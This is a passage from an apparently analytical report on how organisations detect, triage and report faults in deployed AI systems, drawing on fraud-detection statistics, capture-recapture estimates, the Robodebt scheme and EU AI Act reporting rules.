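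Automated monitoring was among the fastest methods but revealed few frauds. Lack of use explains only part of this, since 49% of the organisations had some form of proactive data monitoring. Even if all the detections by automated monitoring happened at those organisations, it revealed only about 6% of their frauds. The same calculation for internal audit, which 80% of the organisations had, gives about 19%. But each investigator described only the largest case they had worked on. A fraud that a monitor stops after two weeks stays small, so it is less likely to appear in the data.

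Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that carried out surprise audits and 16 months at those that didn't. For proactive data monitoring the figures were 9 and 16 months, and for a hotline 12 and 17. These differences are encouraging but don't prove that the controls work, because organisations with at least 100 employees were much more likely to have all of these controls, and they differ from small firms in many other ways.

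After allowing for how many organisations offered fraud awareness training, trained employees were about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, not more than twice as likely, as ACFE says. ACFE bases its claim on the fact that 71% of the employees who gave such tips had been trained and 29% had not. But 67% of all the organisations trained their employees, so trained employees would have supplied about two-thirds of the tips even if training had no effect. This evidence therefore doesn't show that a retailer would double its reports of AI errors by training staff to recognise them.

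### Undetected frauds and concealment

The percentages are shares of detected frauds, so they don't show what share of all frauds each channel finds. If half of all frauds go undetected, tips reveal about 21% of the total, not 43%. The survey also included only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. And 22% of the respondents were internal auditors, who may have been more likely to describe frauds that their own departments found.

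Selection also affects the durations. A fraud usually reaches the police only after the organisation's own checks have missed it, so it has already lasted a long time, and the 24 months for police notifications doesn't mean that the police are slow. Automated monitoring may look fast partly because it catches frauds that are easy to detect.

Fraud also differs from AI faults in that people usually try to hide it. Fraudsters tried to conceal all but 11% of the frauds, and in 39% they created false physical documents. An assistant that misquotes the refund terms leaves its wrong answer in the log, where an auditor can read it. However, about 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign that colleagues could notice. The signs that ACFE associates with the largest losses include refusing to take holidays and being unusually close to a supplier or customer. Staff can't notice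 anything similar about a support assistant. Both differences suggest that tips have a smaller advantage over audits for AI faults than for fraud, at least if the auditors read outputs.

Some AI faults are hard to see even though nobody is hiding them. In the agent system that Wu studied, a badly encoded character caused requests to a language model to fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where a later step expected research notes. The model at that step turned the error messages into an analysis of an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to its user as a normal-looking routine digest.

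*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices, found that no easily computed signal from a single answer separated the model's confident errors from its confident correct answers. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers helped, but a customer who asks only once has nothing to compare.

### Which channel suits which fault

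The refund fault is steady, moderately common and visible to anyone who knows the policy. The channels would rank differently for other faults.

| Kind of fault | Example at the retailer | Most suitable channel | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and visible | The assistant replies in the wrong language | Complaints | Yearly audit |
| Slow drift | Refund errors become slightly more common each month | Regular audits that repeat the same questions | Complaints, if the baseline keeps moving |
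| Harm to a small group | Wrong answers only in Polish | Audit that samples each group separately | Total complaint counts |
| Rare and severe | A reply contains another customer's address | Incident reports, with action on a single case | Random samples |
| Actions hidden from users | An agent pays the same refund twice | Audit of actions against payment records | Complaints |

Complaints suit sudden, visible faults because many people notice the same change at once. Anthropic's users, for example, noticed worse answers before the company's own tests detected them.

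A complaint count can miss a slow rise in errors. Suppose the refund error rate rises from zero to 1% over ten months, and complaints about refund terms rise from one a month to five. If staff compare each month only with the one before, they see an average increase of just 0.4 complaints. The retailer should use the first months after launch as a fixed baseline and test every release with the same refund questions.

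An accuracy score can miss drift too. Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) argues that standard metrics fail partly because they measure one moment and report averages. Bajaj cites a case from Pandey's data in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Someone who read 20 answers from the first round and 20 from the last might well have noticed the repetition.

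Faults that harm a small group are hard to see in the total. In the earlier example of wrong answers in Polish, the retailer would get less than one complaint a month if those customers complained at the usual rate, but a small separate sample of Polish conversations would very probably include a wrong answer.

Random samples almost always miss rare, severe faults. If the assistant reveals a stranger's address once a month, a sample of 299 conversations from that month has less than a 1% chance of including that conversation. But the customer who receives the address will probably notice it, as will a member of staff who sees the chat.

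Hidden actions are the hardest for outsiders to report. A customer who receives the same refund twice may not notice, and may not complain if she does. Organisations can look for such actions the way accountants reconcile accounts, by comparing what the agent says it did with a record that the agent can't write, such as the bank's list of payments. They need a separate record because the system's own status record may be wrong. In one of Wu's incidents, a weekly review program recorded that the language model had run even when the call to it had failed, and the review looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

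Board questions aren't listed among the suitable channels because directors rarely see these faults directly. But directors can ask management to fill in a similar table for the company's own systems, in which an empty cell would show that nobody is looking for that kind of fault.

### Why monitoring is faster

A monitor can check every conversation within seconds, without waiting for a customer to notice an error and complain. Suppose the retailer writes a program that compares the number of days in each refund answer with the policy, and it flags 80% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones.

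In a normal month of 2,000 refund conversations, the program raises about 20 false flags, or 0.67 a day. If the alarm goes off at four flags in one day, there is a false alarm about once every seven months. The refund fault raises the number of flags to about 11 a day, so the fourth arrives after roughly nine hours, by which time the assistant has misinformed about five customers. No other channel is nearly as fast. But the program would never detect a stranger's address in a reply or a wrong delivery date.

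In the Microsoft incident data, engineers also resolved problems faster when a monitor had raised them. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to these tickets often including a link to a troubleshooting guide. The type of fault may also contribute, since a service that has stopped responding is probably easier to diagnose than one that gives poor answers.

Generative AI services used a narrower range of monitors. For every 100 incidents that monitors raised, there were about 26 different monitors in generative AI services and 74 in other cloud services. So a few monitors raised many of the AI incidents, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' view that the tools don't yet fully suit these services.

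*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that runs language models, separates loud failures, which produce an error or a crash, from silent ones, which return the normal success code and pass every standard health check but give a wrong result. It argues that engineers fix loud failures because monitors catch them, so silent failures are under-represented in the records that engineers later study. This is plausible, and it means that a company's incident list can make its monitors look better than they are. However, the catalogue has only two silent entries, and it would look much the same if silent failures were rare.

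### How a monitor fails unnoticed

A broken monitor and a healthy system both produce no alarms. Wu's 67 empty checks are one example, and the same system had several others:

- A monitoring script crashed on malformed text and stayed dead for seven days because no other program was checking it.
- During a nine-hour outage, three separate alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. Another program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service had recovered.
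- A backup failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal.

These failures have fairly simple remedies. A separate program can check that the monitor has run recently. Alerts can use a route that still works when the monitored system is down. The monitor's output can have separate codes for a check that found nothing and a check that could not run. The retailer could also feed its refund monitor an invented 60-day answer every morning and have someone investigate if no flag appears within an hour.

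Wu also examined whether the automated governance checks in place before each of 15 incidents could have caught it. None could have done so fully. This is weak evidence by itself because of how Wu selected the incidents, but the reason for the misses is more informative. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of problem. In 13 cases, checks added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same class. Automated checks are evidently much better at catching a fault the second time. To find new faults, Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the system's output without writing any code, and this continued to find more than the automated checks did.

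A second language model can monitor some things a fixed rule can't, such as whether an answer is evasive, but it needs testing too. Wu's model for reviewing the previous day's output found a real fabrication, but it also flagged a complete text as cut off because of the way it sampled the output.

### How often do monitors miss AI faults?

Bajaj's finding that 19 of 36 public failures were silent looks like an answer, but the paper has several weaknesses that should stop anyone from using 53% as a general rate:

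- The abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of these are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns. The 53% does leave them out.
- Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of evaluation, a class that the paper defines as silent. Without that class, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%.
- Bajaj treats the Post Office's Horizon software as an AI system, although it was conventional accounting software.
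- The abstract describes operational failures as always silent, while a table in the paper lists them as delayed. All six examples of them are composites.
- In a worked example about credit decisions, the paper reports that failures have used up 50% of the permitted budget. Its own formula gives 5%.
- Several references carry the year 2025 but have identifiers from mid-2026.

The errors in the budget example and the references don't affect the count, but they suggest that nobody checked the paper carefully. The idea of evaluation blindness doesn't depend on the data and remains useful. The count and Chen and colleagues' larger data set both show that monitors can miss serious AI failures. A retailer can't work out from either source what share of its own faults its monitors miss.

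### Estimating the faults that every channel missed

An organisation can estimate how many faults remain undiscovered from how often two channels find the same fault. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

Suppose that over two years a company finds 30 separate faults through complaints and 20 through audits, and that 6 of them appear on both lists. It knows of 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 faults. Complaints revealed 6 of the 20 faults that the auditors found, or 30%. If complaints also revealed 30% of the faults that the auditors missed, then the 30 faults found through complaints are 30% of all the faults, and the total is 100.

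This simple estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small. The Chapman estimate corrects for that:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults that each channel found, and m is the number that both found. The company gets an estimate of (31 × 21 / 7) − 1 = 92 faults in total. About 48 of these would then be missing from both lists. Complaints would have found roughly 33% of all faults, audits 22%, and the two together 48%.

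The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only six shared faults. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 46 to 138, so the company might have found nearly all its faults or only a third of them. If staff fail to recognise that just one complaint and one audit finding describe the same fault, the overlap falls to five and the estimate rises to about 108. The retailer, with perhaps a handful of faults a year in one assistant, would need to pool data from several systems or years to get a meaningful estimate.

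#### When the channels are not independent

The confidence interval accounts only for random variation. The method also assumes that a fault found by one channel is as likely as any other to be found by the second. In each row below, the company actually has 100 faults, of which one channel finds 30 and the other finds 20.

| How the channels work | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each finds faults independently of the other | 6 | 92 |
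| Both find only the 50 faults that are visible to customers | 12 | 49 |
| Auditors mostly examine systems that customers never see | 2 | 216 |

In the second row, complaints and audits tend to find the same faults, so the overlap is large and the estimate is close to the number of visible faults. The 50 hidden faults don't affect the estimate because neither channel could have found them. The same thing happens if auditors read the complaint log before deciding what to examine.

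In the third row, the channels tend to find different faults. The small overlap suggests that each channel has found only a small share of the faults, so the estimated total is more than twice the true number. Quick repairs can also inflate the estimate. If engineers fix every fault that customers complain about, an auditor who tests the current release can't find those faults again, and the overlap shrinks however good the audit is. Auditors can avoid this by sampling logs from the period when the complaints arrived.

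Complaints and output audits probably tend to miss the same problems, because both depend on what the system tells people. For a company with well-timed audits, an estimate of 92 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Estimating faults separately for each kind of system can remove some of the error. Suppose that in the third row, 50 of the 100 faults are in customer chat and 50 are in internal systems. Complaints found 30 of the chat faults and audits found 4, including 2 that complaints also found. The estimate for chat is (31 × 5 / 3) − 1, or about 51, close to the actual 50. For internal systems, complaints found nothing and audits found 16, so the formula gives 16. The company can't estimate the rest until it has a second channel for those systems, such as staff reports or a comparison with payment records.

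Most incident logs don't contain enough data for the calculation, because they record only how a fault first came to light. The fraud study has the same limitation, so nobody can use it to estimate how many frauds remained hidden. The study of American hospitals measured coverage more directly, because its investigators had found the harm independently.

Engineers normally close an auditor's finding as a duplicate if they already know about the fault from a complaint. They should first note in the fault's record that the audit also found it, and when, because the estimate depends on these duplicates.

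## From a first signal to a management decision

To record that an audit and a customer found the same fault, an engineer needs a place where both findings appear. At the retailer, customer service keeps the complaints, the returns desk has its own incident form, and internal audit files its findings separately. Someone has to combine these records before management can make an informed decision.

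### One register and nine steps

The retailer should keep a single register of every signal about its AI systems, whichever channel it came through. Each entry has the fields of the incident form, links to related entries, an owner and, eventually, a decision with the reason for it. Closed entries stay searchable, because a remark that led to nothing in January may help explain a complaint in June.

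| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Whoever receives the signal enters it in the register the same day | Nobody; staff need no permission |
| 2. Link | The triage lead, who sorts new entries each morning, adds the system, version and topic and connects related entries | Triage lead |
| 3. Rate | She estimates how bad the harm could be and how many people it could reach | Triage lead |
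| 4. Reproduce | An engineer repeats the input on the current version and the previous one | Engineer |
| 5. Limit the harm | The duty manager restricts the system, restores an earlier version or switches it off | Duty manager, at any hour |
| 6. Escalate | The system's owner sees the evidence and chooses a repair | Owner, or an executive if the harm is severe |
| 7. Look back | Staff search past cases for everyone the fault affected | Owner sets the scope; internal audit checks it |
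| 8. Inform | Customer service contacts those people | Head of customer service, with legal advice |
| 9. Check the repair | Someone grades fresh conversations | A person outside the team that made the repair |

The order can change. If a reply contains another customer's address, the duty manager should restrict the assistant immediately, and the engineer can reproduce the fault afterwards.

The reach rating should reflect how many people the fault could affect, not how many have reported it. If two customers report a fault with refunds, it could affect any of the 2,000 customers who discuss refunds with the assistant each month. The severity rating depends largely on whether the organisation can undo the harm. For example, a retailer can correct a refund error, but it can't reverse the disclosure of someone's address to a stranger.

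Reproducing an AI fault usually takes several attempts, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in five, an engineer who asks it once has an 80% chance of seeing a correct answer, so one correct answer doesn't show that the report was wrong.

The owner should be a named person with a deputy, so that staff can reach someone outside office hours. The owner may decide to leave a minor fault alone, but the register must then include the reason and a date for reconsidering the decision.

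### Acting before the cause is known

The duty manager can usually limit the harm from a fault without knowing its cause. Restoring the previous version, for example, only requires evidence that it worked better. The manager should first save the logs and a copy of the faulty version so that engineers can still investigate.

Some faults do harm too quickly to wait for an investigation. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* relays an account by Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind. An employee at a large American retailer had automated customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At that rate, every hour spent looking for the cause while the emails kept going out would have misinformed about 3,000 more people. The account doesn't name the retailer, and Teramind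 sells software for monitoring employees.

Whether to act on an uncertain signal depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *h* the harm it would do each day, and *c* the daily cost of restricting the system. A restriction is worthwhile if *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, or in other words if

p > c / h

Suppose the retailer considers sending all refund conversations to human staff. There are about 67 a day, and at $8 each this would cost about $533 a day. If the fault is real, about 13 customers a day get wrong terms, and at $60 each the harm is about $800 a day. The retailer should therefore send these conversations to staff if it thinks the probability that the fault is real is above 67% ($533 / $800). Adding a link to the written refund policy to every answer costs almost nothing, so one vague report would justify it.

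The harm per customer is a guess until somebody investigates, and people tend to guess low about a system they built. The triage lead should therefore make the estimate, and the retailer should agree in advance on a few cases that need no calculation, such as a leak of personal data or a risk of injury.

### Eight entries about refunds

Suppose that two months after release 14 of the support assistant, the register contains these entries:

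- Two employees at the returns desk reported this month that customers seemed confused about the deadline. Neither saved the conversation.
- Staff tagged five complaints this month as concerning refund terms. That just reaches the alarm threshold, but only about half the alarms at this threshold come from a real fault.
- Nine months ago, an auditor remarked that the release tests asked about refunds only for full-price goods. Management rated the remark as minor, and nobody changed the tests.

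None of these would persuade a busy manager. The triage lead searches the register for "refund", sees all eight entries together and notices that the seven recent ones concern release 14.

She can estimate how much the staff reports add to the evidence from the complaints. Suppose vague reports about refunds normally arrive once every four months, and the fault would add three a month. Two reports in one month are then about 8.4 times as likely with the fault as without it. The complaints alone gave roughly even odds of a fault, so the reports raise the odds to about 8.4 to one, a probability of about 89%. Sending refund conversations to staff becomes worthwhile at 67%, so the combined evidence justifies it, although the complaints alone did not.

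This calculation assumes that the reports and complaints came from different customers. If the two confused customers at the returns desk were among the five who complained, the staff reports add very little, so the triage lead should compare order numbers first. The audit remark is harder to quantify, but it explains how the fault could have passed the release tests and gives a reason to check sale items.

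To settle the question, she asks for a random sample of 299 refund conversations from release 14. The first 14 take about 40 minutes to read and will very probably include a wrong answer. Once a reader finds one, the duty manager sends refund conversations to staff and the engineer starts comparing releases. Reading the other 285 takes about 14 hours and shows how large the problem is. If 60 of the 299 answers are wrong, the estimated error rate in refund conversations is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 25%. That range is equivalent to about 320 to 500 customers a month.

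If all 299 answers had been correct, the triage lead could have closed the entries, citing that result as the reason. The missing test for sale items would still have needed an owner.

### Finding and informing everyone affected

Restoring release 13 protects future customers, but by then the assistant has misinformed about 800 people. The look-back starts with finding when the fault began. The retailer can read small samples of its logs from before and after each release until it knows which release introduced the error. If the logs don't go back far enough, it should assume the fault began before the oldest surviving log.

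Next it has to search the 4,000 refund conversations of the past two months. The monitoring program described earlier would flag 640 of the 800 wrong answers and 32 correct ones, and staff can read all 672 in about 34 hours. The other 160 wrong answers would be among the 3,328 unflagged conversations, which would take another 166 hours to read.

In a random sample of 299 unflagged conversations, the retailer would find about 14 wrong answers and learn that its search had missed many people. It could then improve the search or write to all 4,000 customers with the correct terms and an offer to honour the wrong ones. Writing to everyone takes far less work but would puzzle the 3,200 customers who got the right answer.

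If the retailer can work out that it owes a customer money, the customer shouldn't have to apply for it. The retailer can link the wrong answers to its purchase records, find the people whose returns the desk refused, and pay them directly. Its message to affected customers should give the correct terms, explain the mistake and name someone who can answer questions. Some customers will have decided not to buy something, or thrown goods away, because of what the assistant told them, so the message should also invite them to come forward.

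### How ready organisations are

ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) covers more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Of these, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. About four in five of those who gave a time said an hour or less, so the poll is better evidence that respondents don't know how long a halt would take than that it would be slow. Some may not know because someone else would stop the system.

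An hour would be soon enough for the retailer's assistant, which gives fewer than one wrong refund answer an hour, but much too long for the automated emails that Walter described.

ISACA's survey results suggest that many professionals would have no instructions to follow if they needed to shut down or override an AI system. In *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for doing so. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said they had one that was tested regularly.

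Explaining an incident may be even harder than stopping it. ISACA's preview reports that 43% of respondents had "high confidence" that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. But an ISACA (2026) post on the same findings describes the 43% as "completely or fairly confident", so the share with high confidence is probably smaller. Another 27% had little or no confidence.

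The poll also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% didn't know. Different organisations may reasonably assign the responsibility to different people, so the 20% who didn't know are a clearer sign of trouble than the variation in the other answers. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI governance, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

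In a 2026 Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, reported by Entrepreneur, about a quarter said that the employee using an AI agent should answer for a serious mistake. Another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the vendor, and roughly as many were unsure. Because the respondents worked at different companies, their answers don't prove that managers within one company would disagree.

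A survey by the consulting firm Pearl Meyer provides better evidence of confusion within companies. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reports that only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of directors. Since the directors were more confident than the people who would have to act, a board shouldn't assume that its managers know who can switch a system off.

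### Robodebt: years of signals without a decision

A register would help an organisation whose managers want to know about faults. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many signals reached people with authority, but the scheme continued. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Its rule-based software applied a fixed formula and did not learn from data.

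The Department of Human Services compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the software divided the income reported by the employer evenly over the fortnights it covered. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits only in the other half, when she earned nothing. If the employer's figure covered the whole year, the software would assign her $500 of income in every fortnight and could calculate a debt she did not owe.

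A royal commission investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. The table draws on the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and on a summary of the full report released by the prime minister's department (PM&C). It also uses press accounts of the staff warnings.

| Signal | Date | What happened to it | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Late 2014 | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, which said that no new legislation was required | Escalation |
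| The department's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | 2014 | Staff continued to develop the proposal | Rating the severity |
| A compliance officer warned that the scheme was taking money from vulnerable people | By mid-2017 | Nobody acted, and she retired | Escalation |
| Recipients, welfare groups and journalists described wrong debts | From December 2016 | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics | Limiting the harm |
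| The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated | Early 2017 | Officials gave him a false explanation, and his report did not question the scheme's legality | Confirming the fault |
| Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | From 2017 | The department corrected those cases and continued averaging | Look-back |
| Outside lawyers drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | August 2018 | Nobody finalised it or acted on it | Decision by the owner |

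The 2014 analysis reproduced the fault before the scheme began. Averaged debts almost always differed from the correct amounts, so the method needed much more testing, although the summary doesn't say how large the differences were. Instead, the department went from a limited release covering about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, without properly evaluating its pilots. By 27 January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people through the online system.

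Staff closest to the work could see the problem. The Canberra Times reports that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from people but was ignored. Macdonald (2023) writes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that other public servants said they felt silenced when they raised concerns.

The ombudsman's investigation made the scheme harder to challenge. At first he received only a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 document and falsely claimed that they had since changed the process to address the concerns in it. His report of April 2017 described many technical problems but accepted the rules behind the calculations, and ministers and officials cited it for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. An investigator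 who relies on an organisation's own account of its system can therefore do harm by clearing it.

Each tribunal ruling gave the department a reason to examine every other debt calculated by averaging, but the department treated each one as a single person's dispute, as Air Canada had done in its chatbot case. First-level rulings were not public, and the department did not appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that an appeal would have brought the cases into the open. The senior official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

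Two court cases forced a decision. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging, but it also asked the Solicitor-General for advice. He concluded in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. That was almost three years after the public complaints and 15 months after the outside lawyers' draft. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

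The fault was in officials' decision to use averaging. The software calculated what they had designed it to calculate, so it did not misbehave in the sense used here. A shared register would probably not have stopped the officials, since several senior people already knew of the legal problem. In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. A register is less useful against concealment unless somebody outside management, such as internal audit, can read it without asking.

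Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would also suit a company. The commission recommended that draft legal advice be finalised within three months, or that someone document why it was not. It also recommended that agencies identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff. The retailer could likewise set a deadline for its register by sending any entry without a decision after one month to the audit committee.

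### Reporting duties under the EU AI Act

For some AI systems, the law also sets deadlines for reporting problems outside the organisation. The EU's AI Act sets them for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The retailer's support assistant would not normally be high-risk, but software that ranks the retailer's job applicants probably would be.

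Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a system after selling it. The provider must have a written plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Besides deaths and serious damage to property, the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Indirect harm counts too. Articles 26 and 73 divide the reporting as follows:

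| Event | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Deployer tells the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspends use | Without undue delay |
| Deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Serious incident, general rule | Provider tells the authority in the country where it happened | 15 days at most |
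| Death | Provider tells the authority | 10 days at most |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider tells the authority | 2 days at most |

The maximum reporting periods run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Under the general rule, a provider must report sooner if it has already established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

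The reporting period can start when the deployer learns of a serious incident, so a deployer that is slow to tell the provider can leave it less time to report. If an employer learns of a serious incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 11 March, the provider may have only five of its 15 days left. The Act doesn't define when a company becomes aware, so the safest start date is the date of the first register entry from which someone could have recognised the incident.

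The provider must also investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who overwrites the faulty version while looking for the cause could break this rule. The provider can protect people and preserve the evidence by suspending the system and saving a copy.

These duties are not yet in full effect. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. Articles 72 and 73 are in a separate chapter from the main high-risk requirements, but they cover only high-risk systems, so in practice the same dates should apply.

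### Testing the route with a planted fault

An organisation can measure how long a signal takes to reach the person who can act on it by sending a test signal. The simplest test is to submit invented complaints, as suggested earlier. A more demanding one is to plant a fault that no real customer can encounter. For example, the retailer could set up a test account for which the assistant gives a refund limit of 60 days, then have a tester buy something and show the assistant's answer on her phone at the returns desk.

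Two managers should know about the test in advance, so that they can stop it if someone is about to switch off the assistant for everyone. The staff who handle the signal shouldn't know, because they would treat it with unusual care. The tester writes down when the signal reaches each stage:

| Stage | Time | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tester shows the wrong answer at the returns desk | Monday 10:00 | 0 |
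| Employee sends an incident report | Monday 16:00 | 6 hours |
| Report appears in the register | Wednesday 10:00 | 2 days |
| Triage lead links it to release 14 and assigns it to the owner | Thursday 10:00 | 3 days |
| Owner reads it | Tuesday 10:00 | 8 days |

In this example, five of the eight days passed after the triage lead had assigned the report. A better form for the returns desk would have saved a few hours at most, while a phone call to the owner or her deputy could have saved most of a week. With the real refund fault, the assistant would have given wrong information to about 67 customers in those five days.

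One test can go unusually well or badly, so the retailer should run about a dozen a year, through different channels and at different times, including a weekend. The results should include test complaints that never arrive, counted as the longest delays. Suppose seven of 12 complaints reach the owner, after 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 days, and five disappear. Leaving out those five would lower the median delay from five days to two. Even if all 12 arrive, the retailer can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 78% of such complaints get through.

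The same exercise can test whether staff can stop a system. At a quiet hour, the duty manager receives an invented report of a data leak and has to take the assistant offline. The tester measures the time from the report until the assistant gives its last answer, and checks that customers can still reach a person. Afterwards, the managers explain the test to everyone involved. They shouldn't punish the employee who missed the signal, because staff would then learn to recognise testers, and the next test would mostly measure how well they do that.
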